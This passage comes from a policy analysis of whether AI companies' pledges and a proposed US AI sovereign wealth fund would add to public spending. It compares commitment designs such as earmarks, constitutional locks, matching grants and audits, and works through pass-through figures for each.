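Anthropic could offset the fund's payouts by cutting these existing programmes. Suppose the fund begins to distribute $1 billion a year and Anthropic ends a matching programme that costs $541 million. Company giving rises by only $459 million, so donor pass-through is about 0.46. If employees then pledge less because Anthropic no longer matches their donations, pass-through falls further. At $10 billion a year, the same cut would leave pass-through at about 0.95, but the published terms don't require a payout that large.

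Anthropic could also move work between the company and the fund. It says it keeps safety research, biomedical research and Claude discounts for nonprofits inside the company because they have both public and commercial value. If the fund later paid for the discounts, nonprofits would get the same service and the company would collect money it had given up. Anthropic has not said it will do this. A rule barring the fund from taking over existing programmes would prevent it, provided someone outside the company could check that the rule was followed.

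### Musk's promise of SpaceX shares

The day after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk promised to give one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The gift would take more than 70 million shares, one for each child in the United States.

In one respect, this is the most specific of the promises. It names the recipients, the amount for each and the year, so anyone could check whether the shares had arrived. It would also be difficult to give the money to someone else and still technically keep the promise. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments leave the choice of recipients for later.

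But it is a public statement of intent, and courts generally don't enforce a promise to make a gift when the recipient has given nothing in return. Musk would bear the cost if the shares came from his own holdings, while all SpaceX shareholders would share it if the company issued new ones. Pollard and Grantham-Philips note that Musk has tended to avoid traditional philanthropy, so he may have less existing giving to cut.

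Families could still lose some of the benefit, because some US welfare programmes limit a household's assets and a share in a child's name might count towards that limit. Alaska had to write a special rule to keep its dividend from reducing poor families' aid, and a private giver can't change welfare rules on its own.

### The commitments compared

None of these commitments specifies what the giver would otherwise have donated. Anthropic's $83 starting point is for measuring the company's growth, not growth in its giving. The OpenAI Foundation's shares have the strongest legal protection, because they belong to a charity that state attorneys general oversee, but the law does far more to protect the shares than to guarantee that any money is paid out.

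| Commitment | Who holds the asset | Who decides on payments | What must be paid, and when | Who can enforce it | Stated baseline for giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original cap, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit held a claim on profits above investors' limits | The terms fixed the nonprofit's claim; its board decided how to spend the money | Everything above the limits, once investors reached them | The nonprofit, with oversight by attorneys general | None |
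| OpenAI Foundation's shareholding | The Foundation, a charity | The Foundation's board, which overlapped almost entirely with the company's in October 2025 | $25 billion promised with no deadline; at least $1 billion expected in the year from March 2026 | Attorneys general can protect the charitable assets, but grant seekers have no claim | None |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | An LLC that Anthropic owns | Anthropic's board, until it approves another structure | No minimum or date | Large enough shareholders can sue over directors' general duties; intended recipients cannot | None |
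| Anthropic founders' pledges | The founders | Each founder | 80 percent of their shares, with no date; revocable | Nobody, while the pledges remain revocable | None |
| Musk's SpaceX promise | Not specified | Musk | One share for each child in the United States in 2027 | Probably nobody | None |

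## Would a government AI wealth fund add to what citizens receive?

If the government owned shares in AI companies, the public would depend on Congress, rather than company boards, to pay out. Congress already spends heavily on most of the things an AI fund is meant to provide. Under the largest US proposal, it could legally spend the fund's money on health care while cutting tax-funded health care spending by the same amount.

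### The proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in new shares, on any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. The tax would cover makers of AI chips, data centers and advanced robots as well as AI models. A public fund would then own half of each company. A company that later issued more shares, even to its own staff, would owe the fund a matching number, so it couldn't dilute the public's stake in the way critics feared under the Windfall Clause.

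Senator Sanders introduced the bill with no official cosponsors (Fortune, 2026), and Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

OpenAI had proposed a "public wealth fund" earlier in the year, which would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then asked to meet Senator Sanders. Altman told the senator that he wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but couldn't support a 50 percent stake, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company (*OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

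President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake, and his administration had already taken 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. But in June there was no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. According to Fortune, the commerce secretary favored a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Vice President Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*).

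Other politicians would tax AI instead of owning it, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several examples. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia has approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. A government could also tax AI use, for example by charging businesses a small amount for each unit of text they buy from an AI model.

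### The spending clause in the Sanders bill

According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would pay the Treasury 5 percent of its value each year for direct payments "and other measures" to raise living standards. The bill itself only authorizes Congress to appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. No money would leave the fund until Congress passed a separate appropriation, and Congress could appropriate less than 5 percent or nothing.

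Congress would also decide how to spend the money. The bill lists direct payments and a decent standard of living, "including health care, education, housing, and a healthy and habitable environment", and leaves the details to later laws. It sets no minimum for direct payments and gives nobody a right to a particular sum. An independent seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares but would have no say over the spending.

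These purposes are so broad that the earmark would probably not constrain Congress. Federal spending apart from defense and interest is a little over $5 trillion a year, according to figures in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026). A payout of $350 billion would be about 7 percent of that, and much of the $5 trillion already goes to purposes on the bill's list. As in the budget model, Congress would have plenty of existing money to withdraw from those purposes. The bill has no maintenance-of-effort rule or ban on supplanting.

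The payout could also swing widely, because the bill averages the fund's value over the months of a single fiscal year, while Alaska uses five years. If AI shares lost half their value and stayed there, the authorized payout would halve within about a year. Under a five-year average, it would fall by only 10 percent in the first year. The government would own half of each company and so would bear half of any fall in value, and citizens who had come to rely on the payments would receive less. The bill's summary says that companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but that overlooks the drop in the value of the government's shares, even though it would have paid nothing for them.

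### How much each person would gain

Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives the estimate behind the promised payment of more than $1,000 a person:

- annual payout: 5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion
- payment per person: $350 billion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030

Now suppose Congress sends out the full $350 billion but cuts existing benefits by $175 billion. Citizens as a group gain the other $175 billion, about $515 each, so pass-through is 0.5.

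But few people would gain $515, because everyone would get the payment while the cut would fall only on people who receive the benefits. If the whole cut fell on the poorest quarter of the population, those 85 million people would lose an average of $2,060 each and receive $1,030. They would be $1,030 worse off on average, while everyone else would be $1,030 better off.

Smaller stakes would produce much smaller payments. The table uses Senator Sanders's valuation of the companies, which implies a total of $14 trillion, and Stan's figure of $850 billion for OpenAI. It assumes the same 5 percent payout in each case.

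| Public stake | Value of stake | Annual payout | Per person | Per person if half replaces existing benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all the companies the bill covers | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 | $515 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 | $51 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6.25 | $3.13 |

Even the $1,030 depends on cash that the companies may not pay. Under the bill, a payout can't require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call reports that Senator Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. If their dividends came to 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 a person. Anthropic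 doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future.

### Cuts to existing benefits

Some benefits could fall without any new decision by Congress. Alaska replaces welfare benefits that poor families lose because of its dividend, but the Senate bill has no such rule. A family of four would receive about $4,120 from the fund. If the family lost 30 cents in food stamps for each of those dollars, its net gain would be about $2,880.

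Congress could also cut benefits deliberately. Dynan and colleagues point out that proposals for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, often treat it as a replacement for some or all existing programs. They cite Hoynes and Rothstein, who found that such a payment would direct much more of the money to childless adults who are neither elderly nor disabled than existing programs do. A payment of $1,030 a year is too small to replace Social Security or food stamps outright, but Congress would be more tempted to replace them if the fund grew.

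The hardest cut to detect would be slower growth in other spending. Dynan and colleagues project that if AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year and current policies continue, the spending Congress sets each year, on things such as defense, education and research, would fall from 6.1 percent of national output in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. In recent decades, though, Congress has kept this spending roughly in step with the economy. If the AI fund paid to keep education at its usual share of output, spending would be higher than projected but no higher than if Congress had followed its usual practice, and either is a reasonable baseline for judging whether the fund added anything.

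### Bigger deficits and lower taxes

Citizens could get their full payments and still gain little if the fund led the government to borrow more. Suppose Congress pays out $350 billion from the fund and, feeling richer, also cuts income taxes by $350 billion. Nobody's benefits fall, but the tax cut goes mainly to people who pay a lot of tax, and the government must borrow to replace the lost revenue. Future taxpayers then owe an extra $350 billion plus interest.

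Official forecasts could encourage this. Shares have a higher expected return than government bonds because they are riskier. Dynan and colleagues warn that a forecast that counts the higher return but ignores the risk would make the budget look healthier than it is. If forecasters assumed that a $7 trillion fund would earn 7 percent and it earned 2 percent, they would overestimate its earnings that year by $350 billion. By then, Congress might have passed tax cuts or made spending promises that were hard to reverse.

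Dividends that Congress left in the fund might not add to national saving either. If the fund had to lend them to the government, as most federal trust funds do, it would be unclear whether they added to saving, as it is for Social Security's surpluses.

The government would also lose some tax revenue, because private shareholders would have paid tax on part of the fund's $350 billion if they had received it. At 9 percent, the effective rate that Dynan and colleagues assume for capital gains, the loss would be $31.5 billion a year, or about $93 a person.

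Some of the fund's OpenAI shares would in effect come from a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Issuing new shares to the fund would halve every existing holder's percentage, so the foundation's stake would fall from about 26 percent of OpenAI to 13 percent. About 26 cents of each dollar of OpenAI stock that the public received would therefore come from the foundation. Americans might still prefer to have Congress spend the money, but the fund would add less to public purposes than its size suggests.

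A voluntary stake might also replace a tax or regulation, as a Windfall Clause donation could. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable.

### Filling the gap left by wage taxes

The US government relies heavily on taxing wages, so it collects less from the same growth when the gains go to owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate this effect in a scenario where AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth, 6 percent of workers permanently lose their jobs, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population.

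They assume that the government would collect about $15 of every extra $100 of this income. New investments are taxed at about 10 percent on average. Existing assets and unusually high profits are taxed at about 28 percent, counting both corporate and capital gains taxes. An even mix gives 19 percent, which they reduce to 15 percent to allow for evasion. If the same people instead received the extra income as a mixture of wages and capital income, the government would collect about $25.90 of every $100.

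Over 30 years, the extra growth from AI would make a very large difference to federal debt. Without it, the debt would rise from 101 percent of national output to 175 percent.

| Who gets the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No extra growth from AI | none | 175% of output |
| Capital owners only | 49 points | 126% |
| Capital owners and workers in the richest fifth | 94 points | 81% |

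AI therefore improves the federal budget even in the worst scenario for workers. The researchers acknowledge that some of this improvement may not be real, because it depends on Congress letting many programs shrink relative to the economy. Debt still ends up higher than today, so Congress would have a strong reason to use an AI fund to hold down borrowing.

The shortage would be clearest in Social Security and Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, because payroll taxes on wages help pay for both. Six percent of the US labor force is about 10 million people. If each had earned $60,000 and payroll taxes took 15 percent, the government would lose about $92 billion a year in payroll taxes when those jobs disappeared. That is roughly a quarter of the $350 billion payout, or $270 a person. This leaves out lost income tax and the cost of supporting people without work.

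Whether using the fund to replace this revenue counts as supplanting depends on what Congress would have done without the fund. If Congress would have cut pensions by $92 billion, retirees would receive $92 billion more because of the fund. If Congress would instead have raised taxes on capital by that amount, retirees would gain nothing from the fund and the owners of capital would save $92 billion.

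A tax on AI use has the same problem. Faivre and Cen suggest that it could replace lost payroll tax revenue, and they also want AI revenue to help displaced workers, but the same dollar can't do both. If an AI tax raised $92 billion and payroll tax revenue fell by the same amount, the government would have no more money for retraining than before.

### Should AI revenue have an earmark?

Faivre and Cen advise governments to earmark AI tax revenue if they want it to reach the people AI has harmed. Their precedent is California's Proposition 56, a 2016 ballot measure that raised tobacco taxes and paid for school programs to prevent tobacco use. But most of the money went to Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes, where the earmark worked much less well.

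California's Proposition 56, a tobacco tax measure, required the new money to supplement rather than replace existing spending in several areas. Doctors expected it to raise what Medi-Cal paid them, but the measure left the amounts to the legislature. Their chief lobbyist said they had wanted to show "our willingness to have faith in the Legislature", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dispute over tobacco tax money sparks a budget brawl between the governor* (2017). Two months after the vote, Governor Jerry Brown proposed a budget with no new money for higher payments. LAist's *California budget deal* reports that he wanted to put all of Medi-Cal's tobacco money into its general operating costs. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *An Overview of the Governor's Proposition 56 Proposals* (2017) examines whether this would break the rule against replacing existing spending.

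The two sides compromised. The California Budget & Policy Center says the tax was expected to raise nearly $1.3 billion for Medi-Cal that year. At least $546 million went to higher payments. If the rest of that revenue replaced money the state would have spent anyway, pass-through was about 0.42. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2019) later confirmed that some of the revenue had offset the state's own spending on Medi-Cal's rising costs. By then a new governor was proposing to end the offset and use all the money for higher payments.

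So the earmark did help, but only because an organized group knew what it had been promised and fought for it. Doctors have a powerful association, but workers who lose their jobs to AI will be scattered across many occupations, and most will have no organization to monitor the budget for them.

The budget model suggests that an earmark would work better for a purpose with little existing funding, such as AI oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million in 2026 for AI research at NIST, the federal standards agency, including up to $10 million for its AI standards center. If a tax reserved $200 million a year for this work and the existing budget was $55 million, the agency would gain at least $145 million even if Congress withdrew all its own funding, a pass-through of at least 0.725.

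The argument for putting AI revenue into the general budget is that nobody knows what people will need. Dynan and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, which call for different kinds of help. If new jobs replace the old ones, good retraining could be valuable, especially in short programs linked to local employers. If the old jobs aren't replaced, retraining would help much less, and the money might be better spent on public jobs in care or on earlier retirement. A 2026 law reserving AI revenue for retraining could leave the government with too much money for courses and too little for people who couldn't find work afterward.

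The recipients would also be hard to define. An earmark for workers displaced by AI would require officials to decide whether AI, foreign trade or a badly run company had caused each job loss. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this because it doesn't depend on the cause. Faivre and Cen concede that general revenue can follow changing needs, but warn that without an earmark it may not go where its supporters intended.

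The case for flexibility is strongest when Congress and the tax's supporters want to help the same people. If they don't, Congress can use that flexibility to spend the money on something else.

### Would public ownership be harder to undo than a tax?

Supporters of a public fund argue that ownership would last longer than a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but Dynan and colleagues expect larger political and legal obstacles to giving up shares the public owns. They also think companies would find it harder to avoid paying the public. A company that moves profits abroad to cut its taxes does so to benefit its shareholders, and the public would be one of them.

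People may also feel differently about money from a fund than about money from taxes. The writer Noah Smith, whom the researchers quote, thinks taxes seem "adversarial" while government stakes look like "an alignment of interests". Social Security suggests that this could matter. Its benefits have unusual political protection because Americans believe they earned them by working. Citizens might defend a dividend from their own shares in the same way.

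But these advantages mostly protect the shares. Under the Senate bill, Congress would vote on payouts each year, so it could redirect the money without selling any shares. Alaska's dividend is highly visible, but in 2025 legislators paid only 26 percent of the formula amount.

It is also unclear whether Americans would unite behind cash payments. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. As a way to provide an income, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job, 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult, and 24 percent were unsure.

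Putting shares in individual accounts, as the treasury secretary prefers, would make them harder for Congress to redirect because each person would own a particular amount. Congress could still cut other benefits in response. Trump Accounts are also for children, so a 50-year-old who loses a job to AI would get nothing from them directly.

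## Which commitment designs resist reallocation?

Like individual investment accounts, most commitment designs block some kinds of substitution but not others. Some restrain the giver, some the government that receives the money, and a few mainly protect assets.

### Irrevocable gifts to an independent body

A company that gives shares to an independent body, with no right to take them back, can't later spend them on itself. OpenAI's transfer to its Foundation comes close to this design, although the two boards had nearly the same members in October 2025. Anthropic's transfer does not, because the shares went to a company it owns.

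A gift to an independent body doesn't stop the company from cutting its other giving. The body has more power over recipients, since it can refuse to fund anything a government already pays for. To do that well, it must guess what the government would otherwise have spent.

Canada shows that independence can last. According to the Hoover Institution, parliament created CPP Investments in 1997 to invest national pension contributions, and it now manages more than C$700 billion. Its board, not elected officials, appoints the managers and sets investment policy. This is fairly good evidence that the design protects assets, but it is little evidence about additionality, because an independent investor doesn't control the rest of a government's budget.

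### Equal payments to individuals

When everyone receives the same amount under a formula, no agency can add the money to its budget and withdraw its own funds. Each recipient can also check the payment, which is harder with a grant to a retraining programme. But a government can still reduce other benefits, an employer can reduce wages, and the giver can reduce its other donations.

The best evidence on formula payments comes from the French profit-sharing law, though the payments aren't equal. Lower-paid workers kept the whole amount, while managers and engineers lost about as much in wages as they gained from the payments. Where the formula is written also matters, since Alaska's legislators could ignore one that was only in ordinary law.

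Equal payments also give each person little. Divided among 340 million Americans, $10 billion comes to about $29 each. Dividing it among only ten million displaced workers would give each $1,000, but officials would have to decide who qualified.

### Constitutional locks

A legislature can usually undo an earmark it created by changing the statute or waiving the earmark (Minnesota House Research Department, *Earmarking State Tax Revenues*, 2012). A constitutional earmark, often called a lockbox, prevents the legislature from redirecting the money by an ordinary vote.

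Legislators raid unlocked funds mostly when money is short. Illinois took $1.284 billion from its special funds in fiscal 2015, including $250 million from its Road Fund, after an income tax cut left the general budget short. In Texas, diversions of dedicated revenue rose from $4 billion to a forecast $4.9 billion over one two-year budget, the Texas Tribune (2013) reported. The state had dedicated funds for purposes such as coastal protection, oil field cleanup and college tuition loans. The Portland Tribune's *Raiders of the lost dedicated funds* (2026) observes that Oregon's agencies would have little interest in such raids in a good year, but parts of the budget, notably transport, were under stress.

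A raid on a dedicated fund may go unchallenged even where it might be illegal. New Hampshire repeatedly moved money from dedicated funds into its general fund. A lawyer argued that this turned a fee into a tax, which the state constitution requires to be proportional and reasonable. No court had heard the argument when New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) covered the dispute.

Road money has the longest history of spending restrictions. Chodorow (2025), in *Saban, Pope, and the Benefits Theory of Taxation*, traces them to 1934, when Congress offered states extra road funds during the Depression. Congress feared that states would move their own road funds elsewhere, so it required them to keep spending at least as much revenue from motorists' taxes on roads as they already did, an early maintenance-of-effort rule. By 2024, 35 states had constitutional restrictions on such taxes.

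Much then depends on how courts define the locked revenue. Arizona's 1952 amendment covers taxes "relating to" the use of vehicles on public roads, and the pamphlet sent to voters promised that all revenue from road users would go to roads. Voters later approved a surcharge on car rentals to help pay for a football stadium. In 2019 the state's supreme court upheld the surcharge, ruling that the lock applied only to taxes that a person must pay to drive legally or that are triggered by driving on a public road. Phoenix then won a similar case over a rental fee that paid for an airport train and a car rental centre. Chodorow, who advised the plaintiffs in both cases, argues that the ruling lets legislators escape the lock by changing the form of a tax.

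Courts can also interpret the permitted uses broadly. Kentucky's highest court allowed road money to be spent on magazine advertisements for the state's highways, and an Alabama court decided that "highways" included the Mobile Ship Channel. Massachusetts judges, however, ruled out spending road money on subways.

Illinois has one of the broadest locks, an amendment that nearly 80 percent of voters approved in 2016. It forbids governments to divert transport revenue "by transfer, offset, or otherwise". Road builders sued Cook County, which includes Chicago, for putting more than $200 million a year from fuel, vehicle and parking taxes into its public safety fund. The county argued that the amendment didn't cover taxes it imposed under its own powers. The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected that reading in *Illinois Road and Transportation Builders Association v. The County of Cook* (2022).

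The county had also argued that the builders might gain nothing by winning. It said that it would "reconfigure" its revenue to protect its other priorities, and that a local government could cut its transport revenue to keep transport spending flat. For example, the county could cut transport taxes by $200 million and raise another tax by the same amount, which would obey the amendment without giving roads any extra money. The judges declined to speculate about whether the county would or could do this, but a lock on one stream of revenue can't prevent such a substitution. The Minnesota House of Representatives also warns in its guide to earmarks that legislators who dislike an earmark may cut the programme's other funding or change the source of revenue.

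The state government may not be complying either. *Will new state budget skirt law meant to protect transportation money?*, an article by the advocacy group Illinois Policy, reports that only 64 percent of the state's share of sales tax on petrol went into the Road Fund under the law then in force. A quarter of the rest went to schools and three-quarters to general revenue. The group thinks this arguably breaks the amendment. Defenders can point to what lawmakers told voters in 2016 and to that year's ballot summary.

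Open diversion of dedicated funds is easier to measure than substitution. Telephone customers in the United States pay fees for the 911 emergency system, and Congress has required yearly reports on how the money is used. The FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024) found that governments in three states, Nevada, New Jersey and New York, diverted $215.7 million in 2023, or 5.35 percent of the $4.03 billion collected nationwide.

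So about 95 cents of each dollar went to its stated purpose, although the figures rely on state reports, some of which were incomplete. The figures also would not show whether states cut other 911 funding when the fees arrived. In a 2003 draft of Evans and Zhang's lottery study, which Crowley and Hoffer cite, education spending rose by 60 to 80 cents for each earmarked dollar, so 20 to 40 cents did not add to it. The published version implies a somewhat larger loss. Lottery profits and telephone fees differ, but the gap suggests that lawful substitution may take far more money from a purpose than open diversion does.

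A lock therefore restrains a government that wants to spend earmarked money on something else, but it doesn't restrict a donor's other giving. Court cases show that a lock can work against direct diversion, but the evidence that it raises total spending is weak. The two studies of fuel taxes earmarked for roads reached conflicting results, and neither isolated the effect of putting the earmark in a constitution.

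### Paying a share of each extra dollar

The designs described so far are meant to forbid substitution. Matching instead makes it less attractive, because a government that withdraws its own money also loses some of the donor's.

Suppose a government spends $25 of its $100 revenue on schools, and a donor offers to pay half of all school spending, with no limit. Each dollar of the government's own money now buys two dollars of schooling, so it may keep spending $25. School spending then rises to $50, with the donor paying $25, so pass-through is 1. In the budget model, a fixed grant of $25 to the same government has a pass-through of only 0.25.

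The result depends on how strongly the government responds to the lower price. If it decides that 40 of schooling is enough, it pays 20 and the donor pays 20. Schools gain 15 from the donor's 20, a pass-through of 0.75.

A cap on matching funds can remove the incentive to spend more. Suppose the donor will pay half of school spending, up to 5. The government already spends 25, so it collects the full 5 without spending more and must pay for any further schooling entirely itself, as it would with an ordinary grant. Any pledge of a fixed sum, such as $10 billion, has this problem if recipients can claim all of it for what they already do.

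Matching only new spending avoids that. If the donor pays half of everything above 25, each donated dollar comes with a dollar of new government money, and pass-through can reach 2. But the donor needs a baseline for what the government would have spent without the match. If the government would have raised school spending to 30 anyway and instead raises it to 40, the donor pays 7.5 and schools gain 10, so pass-through is about 1.33. If the government would have spent 40 anyway, the donor still pays 7.5 but schools gain nothing.

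Håkonsen and Lunder (2015), in *Matching versus General Grants*, studied a Norwegian experiment in which the central government converted earmarked grants to 20 municipalities into general grants. This roughly doubled what an extra unit of child care cost those municipalities, and they expanded child care less, on average, than a control group of similar municipalities. Because the experiment removed the earmark and the price subsidy together, it can't show how much each mattered. Still, this is better evidence than exists for most of the other designs, because it compares governments that faced different terms at the same time.

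Many rich countries nonetheless moved away from matching in the 1990s. Bird and Smart (2009) explain in *Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government* that practitioners and academics thought matching distorted local decisions, and that general grants helped central governments control their costs. They cite some evidence that matching has since returned in certain areas.

Matching can favour richer recipients too. A government with revenue of 200 that also spends a quarter of it on schools would receive 50 from the unlimited match, twice as much as the government with revenue of 100. An AI donor that cared about poor regions would have to pay a larger share of school spending there. Under matching, the donor can also fund its half by cutting other gifts.

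### New programmes with no budget to cut

A government can't withdraw its own money from a programme it has never funded. This may be why Georgia's lottery added to education spending, though the state's strong economy and open budget process may also have helped.

The programme has to fund something that existing budgets don't already cover. Title I was a new programme in 1965, but schools already had budgets, and spending in the average southern district rose by only half of the grant. A fund for "AI retraining" could have the same problem if state colleges already taught similar courses. Legislators could also cut a related programme, as may have happened when states with education lotteries expanded merit scholarships and need-based aid fell.

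The protection probably weakens over time. Once the new programme is part of the yearly budget, the government may leave the donor to fund its growth, or decline to start a similar one it would otherwise have created. The design also restrains the donor only if the donor wasn't already paying for such work. The evidence is suggestive at best, since few studies directly compare new programmes with old ones.

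### Audits when the baseline is in dispute

A company's cuts to its other giving are visible only if someone compares its total giving with a baseline. If the company's baseline is published, an outside auditor can make this comparison, and can apply the same test to a government that receives the money.

California already audits school districts' arts spending against a baseline every year. Under Proposition 28, the arts funding law behind the Los Angeles lawsuit, schools received $938 million in 2023–24, according to the research organisation WestEd (2025). The law firm F3 Law says the state's test for supplanting requires a district to spend at least as much on arts from other sources as it did the year before, with an exception for funding sources no longer available.

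Suppose a district spent $10 million of other money last year, including $2 million from a grant that has since expired. It passes if it spends $8 million this year. The exception is reasonable because the district didn't choose to lose the grant. But the auditor has to assume that the district wouldn't have replaced any of the $2 million, and nobody can observe what it would have done.

The test also does not adjust for rising costs. If salaries and other costs rise by 3 percent a year, teaching that costs $10 million today will cost about $11.6 million in five years. A district that still spends $10 million could pass every audit while buying 14 percent less. The test may discourage districts from spending more, because an extra $1 million this year raises next year's baseline.

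Audits haven't settled the arguments over Proposition 28. Davis Vanguard's *Sacramento Grand Jury Calls for Better Oversight of Proposition 28 Funds* (2025) reports a call for stronger checks, although schools already had to certify compliance, publish annual reports and undergo yearly audits.

Auditors can also agree on every payment but disagree about which ones count toward the total. In 2013 the Illinois state auditor found that direct road construction usually received about half of the Road Fund or less. The Center for Municipal Finance's *More Questions than Answers*, a University of Chicago commentary, used the same accounts but also counted staff costs and repayments on road bonds.

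| Fiscal year | Spent on roads, by the auditor's definition | Spent on roads, with staff and bond costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 42% | 87% |
| 2010 | 55% | 89% |
| 2011 | 48% | 87% |
| 2012 | 47% | 86% |

The broader definition seems closer to what the Illinois lock permits, since the lock allows administrative costs and its chief sponsor said that bond repayments counted. By that definition, the lock's supporters had overstated how much road money the state was diverting. The auditor had a stronger case for a narrower finding, that the fund had paid $156.6 million too much for employees' health insurance over two years, because an auditor can trace an overcharge without knowing what the state would otherwise have spent.

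Illinois also shows that a baseline needs consistent accounts. Researchers trying to project the state's budget found that spending moved among hundreds of funds from year to year. One of them, the economist Richard Dye, told NPR Illinois (2012) that "there was no consistently defined state budget". They had to build one before they could measure any change.

For a company, an auditor could at least show how much donor pass-through depends on the baseline. Suppose a company gave $500 million last year, pledges an additional $1 billion for this year, and gives $1.3 billion in total. Measured against last year, giving rose by $800 million, so pass-through is 0.8. If the company's giving had always grown with its revenue, and revenue rose by 50 percent, the baseline is $750 million and pass-through is 0.55. The company could defend either figure afterward, but it couldn't choose the more flattering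 one if it had published a formula for the baseline before making the pledge.

The formula would also have to define giving, including whether discounted products and donations by founders count. No study has measured whether a published baseline makes a company give more.

### Someone with the right to sue

An audit that finds a breach achieves little if nobody can act on the finding. The right to sue does not prevent substitution by itself, but it makes the other terms harder to ignore.

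The Illinois road builders could sue because they stood to lose work. Cook County objected that they couldn't name a contract they had lost. The court reasoned that requiring them to name one would protect the county from any challenge, since a county that diverted the money would never offer the contracts. It was enough that the builders would probably benefit if hundreds of millions of dollars went back to transport.

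Retraining providers might sue over an AI fund for the same reason. Each displaced worker would have less at stake and less money for lawyers, so a pledge could name an organisation to act for them and cover its costs. As with the Windfall Clause, the organisation would also need a remedy valuable enough to justify suing.

Lawsuits are slow. The road builders sued in March 2018, and in April 2022 the courts were still deciding whether their complaint was valid. At $200 million a year, more than $800 million would have gone elsewhere in the meantime. A plaintiff also needs a written term to enforce. If a pledge doesn't mention the company's other giving, the company can cut that giving without breaking the pledge.

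### The same $10 billion through four designs

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast, of how $10 billion would pass through four designs. It uses pass-through measured in the closest programmes available. The last column assumes the company also cuts its other giving to the same purpose by $2 billion, which reduces every result by a fifth.

| Design | Pass-through, and where it comes from | Extra money for the purpose | Extra money if the company cuts $2 billion elsewhere |
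|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant to an existing programme | 0.30–0.70, the usual range for US grants that Crowley and Hoffer report | $3–7 billion | $2.4–5.6 billion |
| Constitutional lock | 0.26 to about 1, from two studies of fuel taxes earmarked for roads | $2.6–10 billion | $2.1–8 billion |
| New programme | 0.50 to nearly 1, from Title I when it began | $5–10 billion | $4–8 billion |
| Formula payments to individuals | About 0 to about 1, from French profit sharing | $0–10 billion | $0–8 billion |

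The ranges overlap too much to rank the designs. The low figure for the lock isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and fuel taxes are only a stand-in for locked revenue in general. The range for ordinary grants measures how much governments raised spending instead of cutting taxes, so it may overstate how much reached a particular purpose.

The spread within each row is more useful. The high figure for a new programme comes from places that had few local taxes to cut, and the high figure for individual payments comes from workers whose wages employers couldn't easily lower. In both cases, the money added most where another party could withdraw little of its own. A donor might therefore learn more by studying the recipient's existing budget than by comparing legal forms.

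The results could also change over time. Gordon found that the gain from later increases in Title I grants had faded within three years, so a $10 billion pledge spread over ten years might do worse than the table suggests. Matching is not in the table because its result depends mainly on whether recipients reach the limit of the fixed sum.

### What strict terms cost

Strict terms can send money to the wrong place. Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research points out that earmarks can leave important programmes short of money and less important ones with more than they need, because some taxes grow faster than others. Indiana taxes fuel by the gallon, so road money doesn't keep up when prices rise. The Pelican Institute's *Louisiana Can’t Afford More Dedicated Funds in the State’s Budget*, a think tank's case against new earmarks, says that the state's hundreds of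 dedicated funds leave legislators a shrinking share of the budget to use in a downturn.

Rules about how to spend the money can be as restrictive as rules about its purpose. Proposition 28 requires districts with at least 500 students to spend 80 percent of the arts funding it provides on staff, even if a school already has a music teacher and lacks instruments. Some California districts returned their money because they feared a lawsuit, so a legal threat that deters misuse can also deter recipients from using the money.

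A lock takes money from other services if it brings in no new revenue. Chicago expected its fuel tax to raise $49 million in 2017 for the fund that paid for police, firefighters and other city services. The city's budget director warned that the Illinois lock would remove the city's discretion over $250 million a year. The Center for Municipal Finance objected that any such harm would be very hard to reverse, because voters would have to amend the constitution again.

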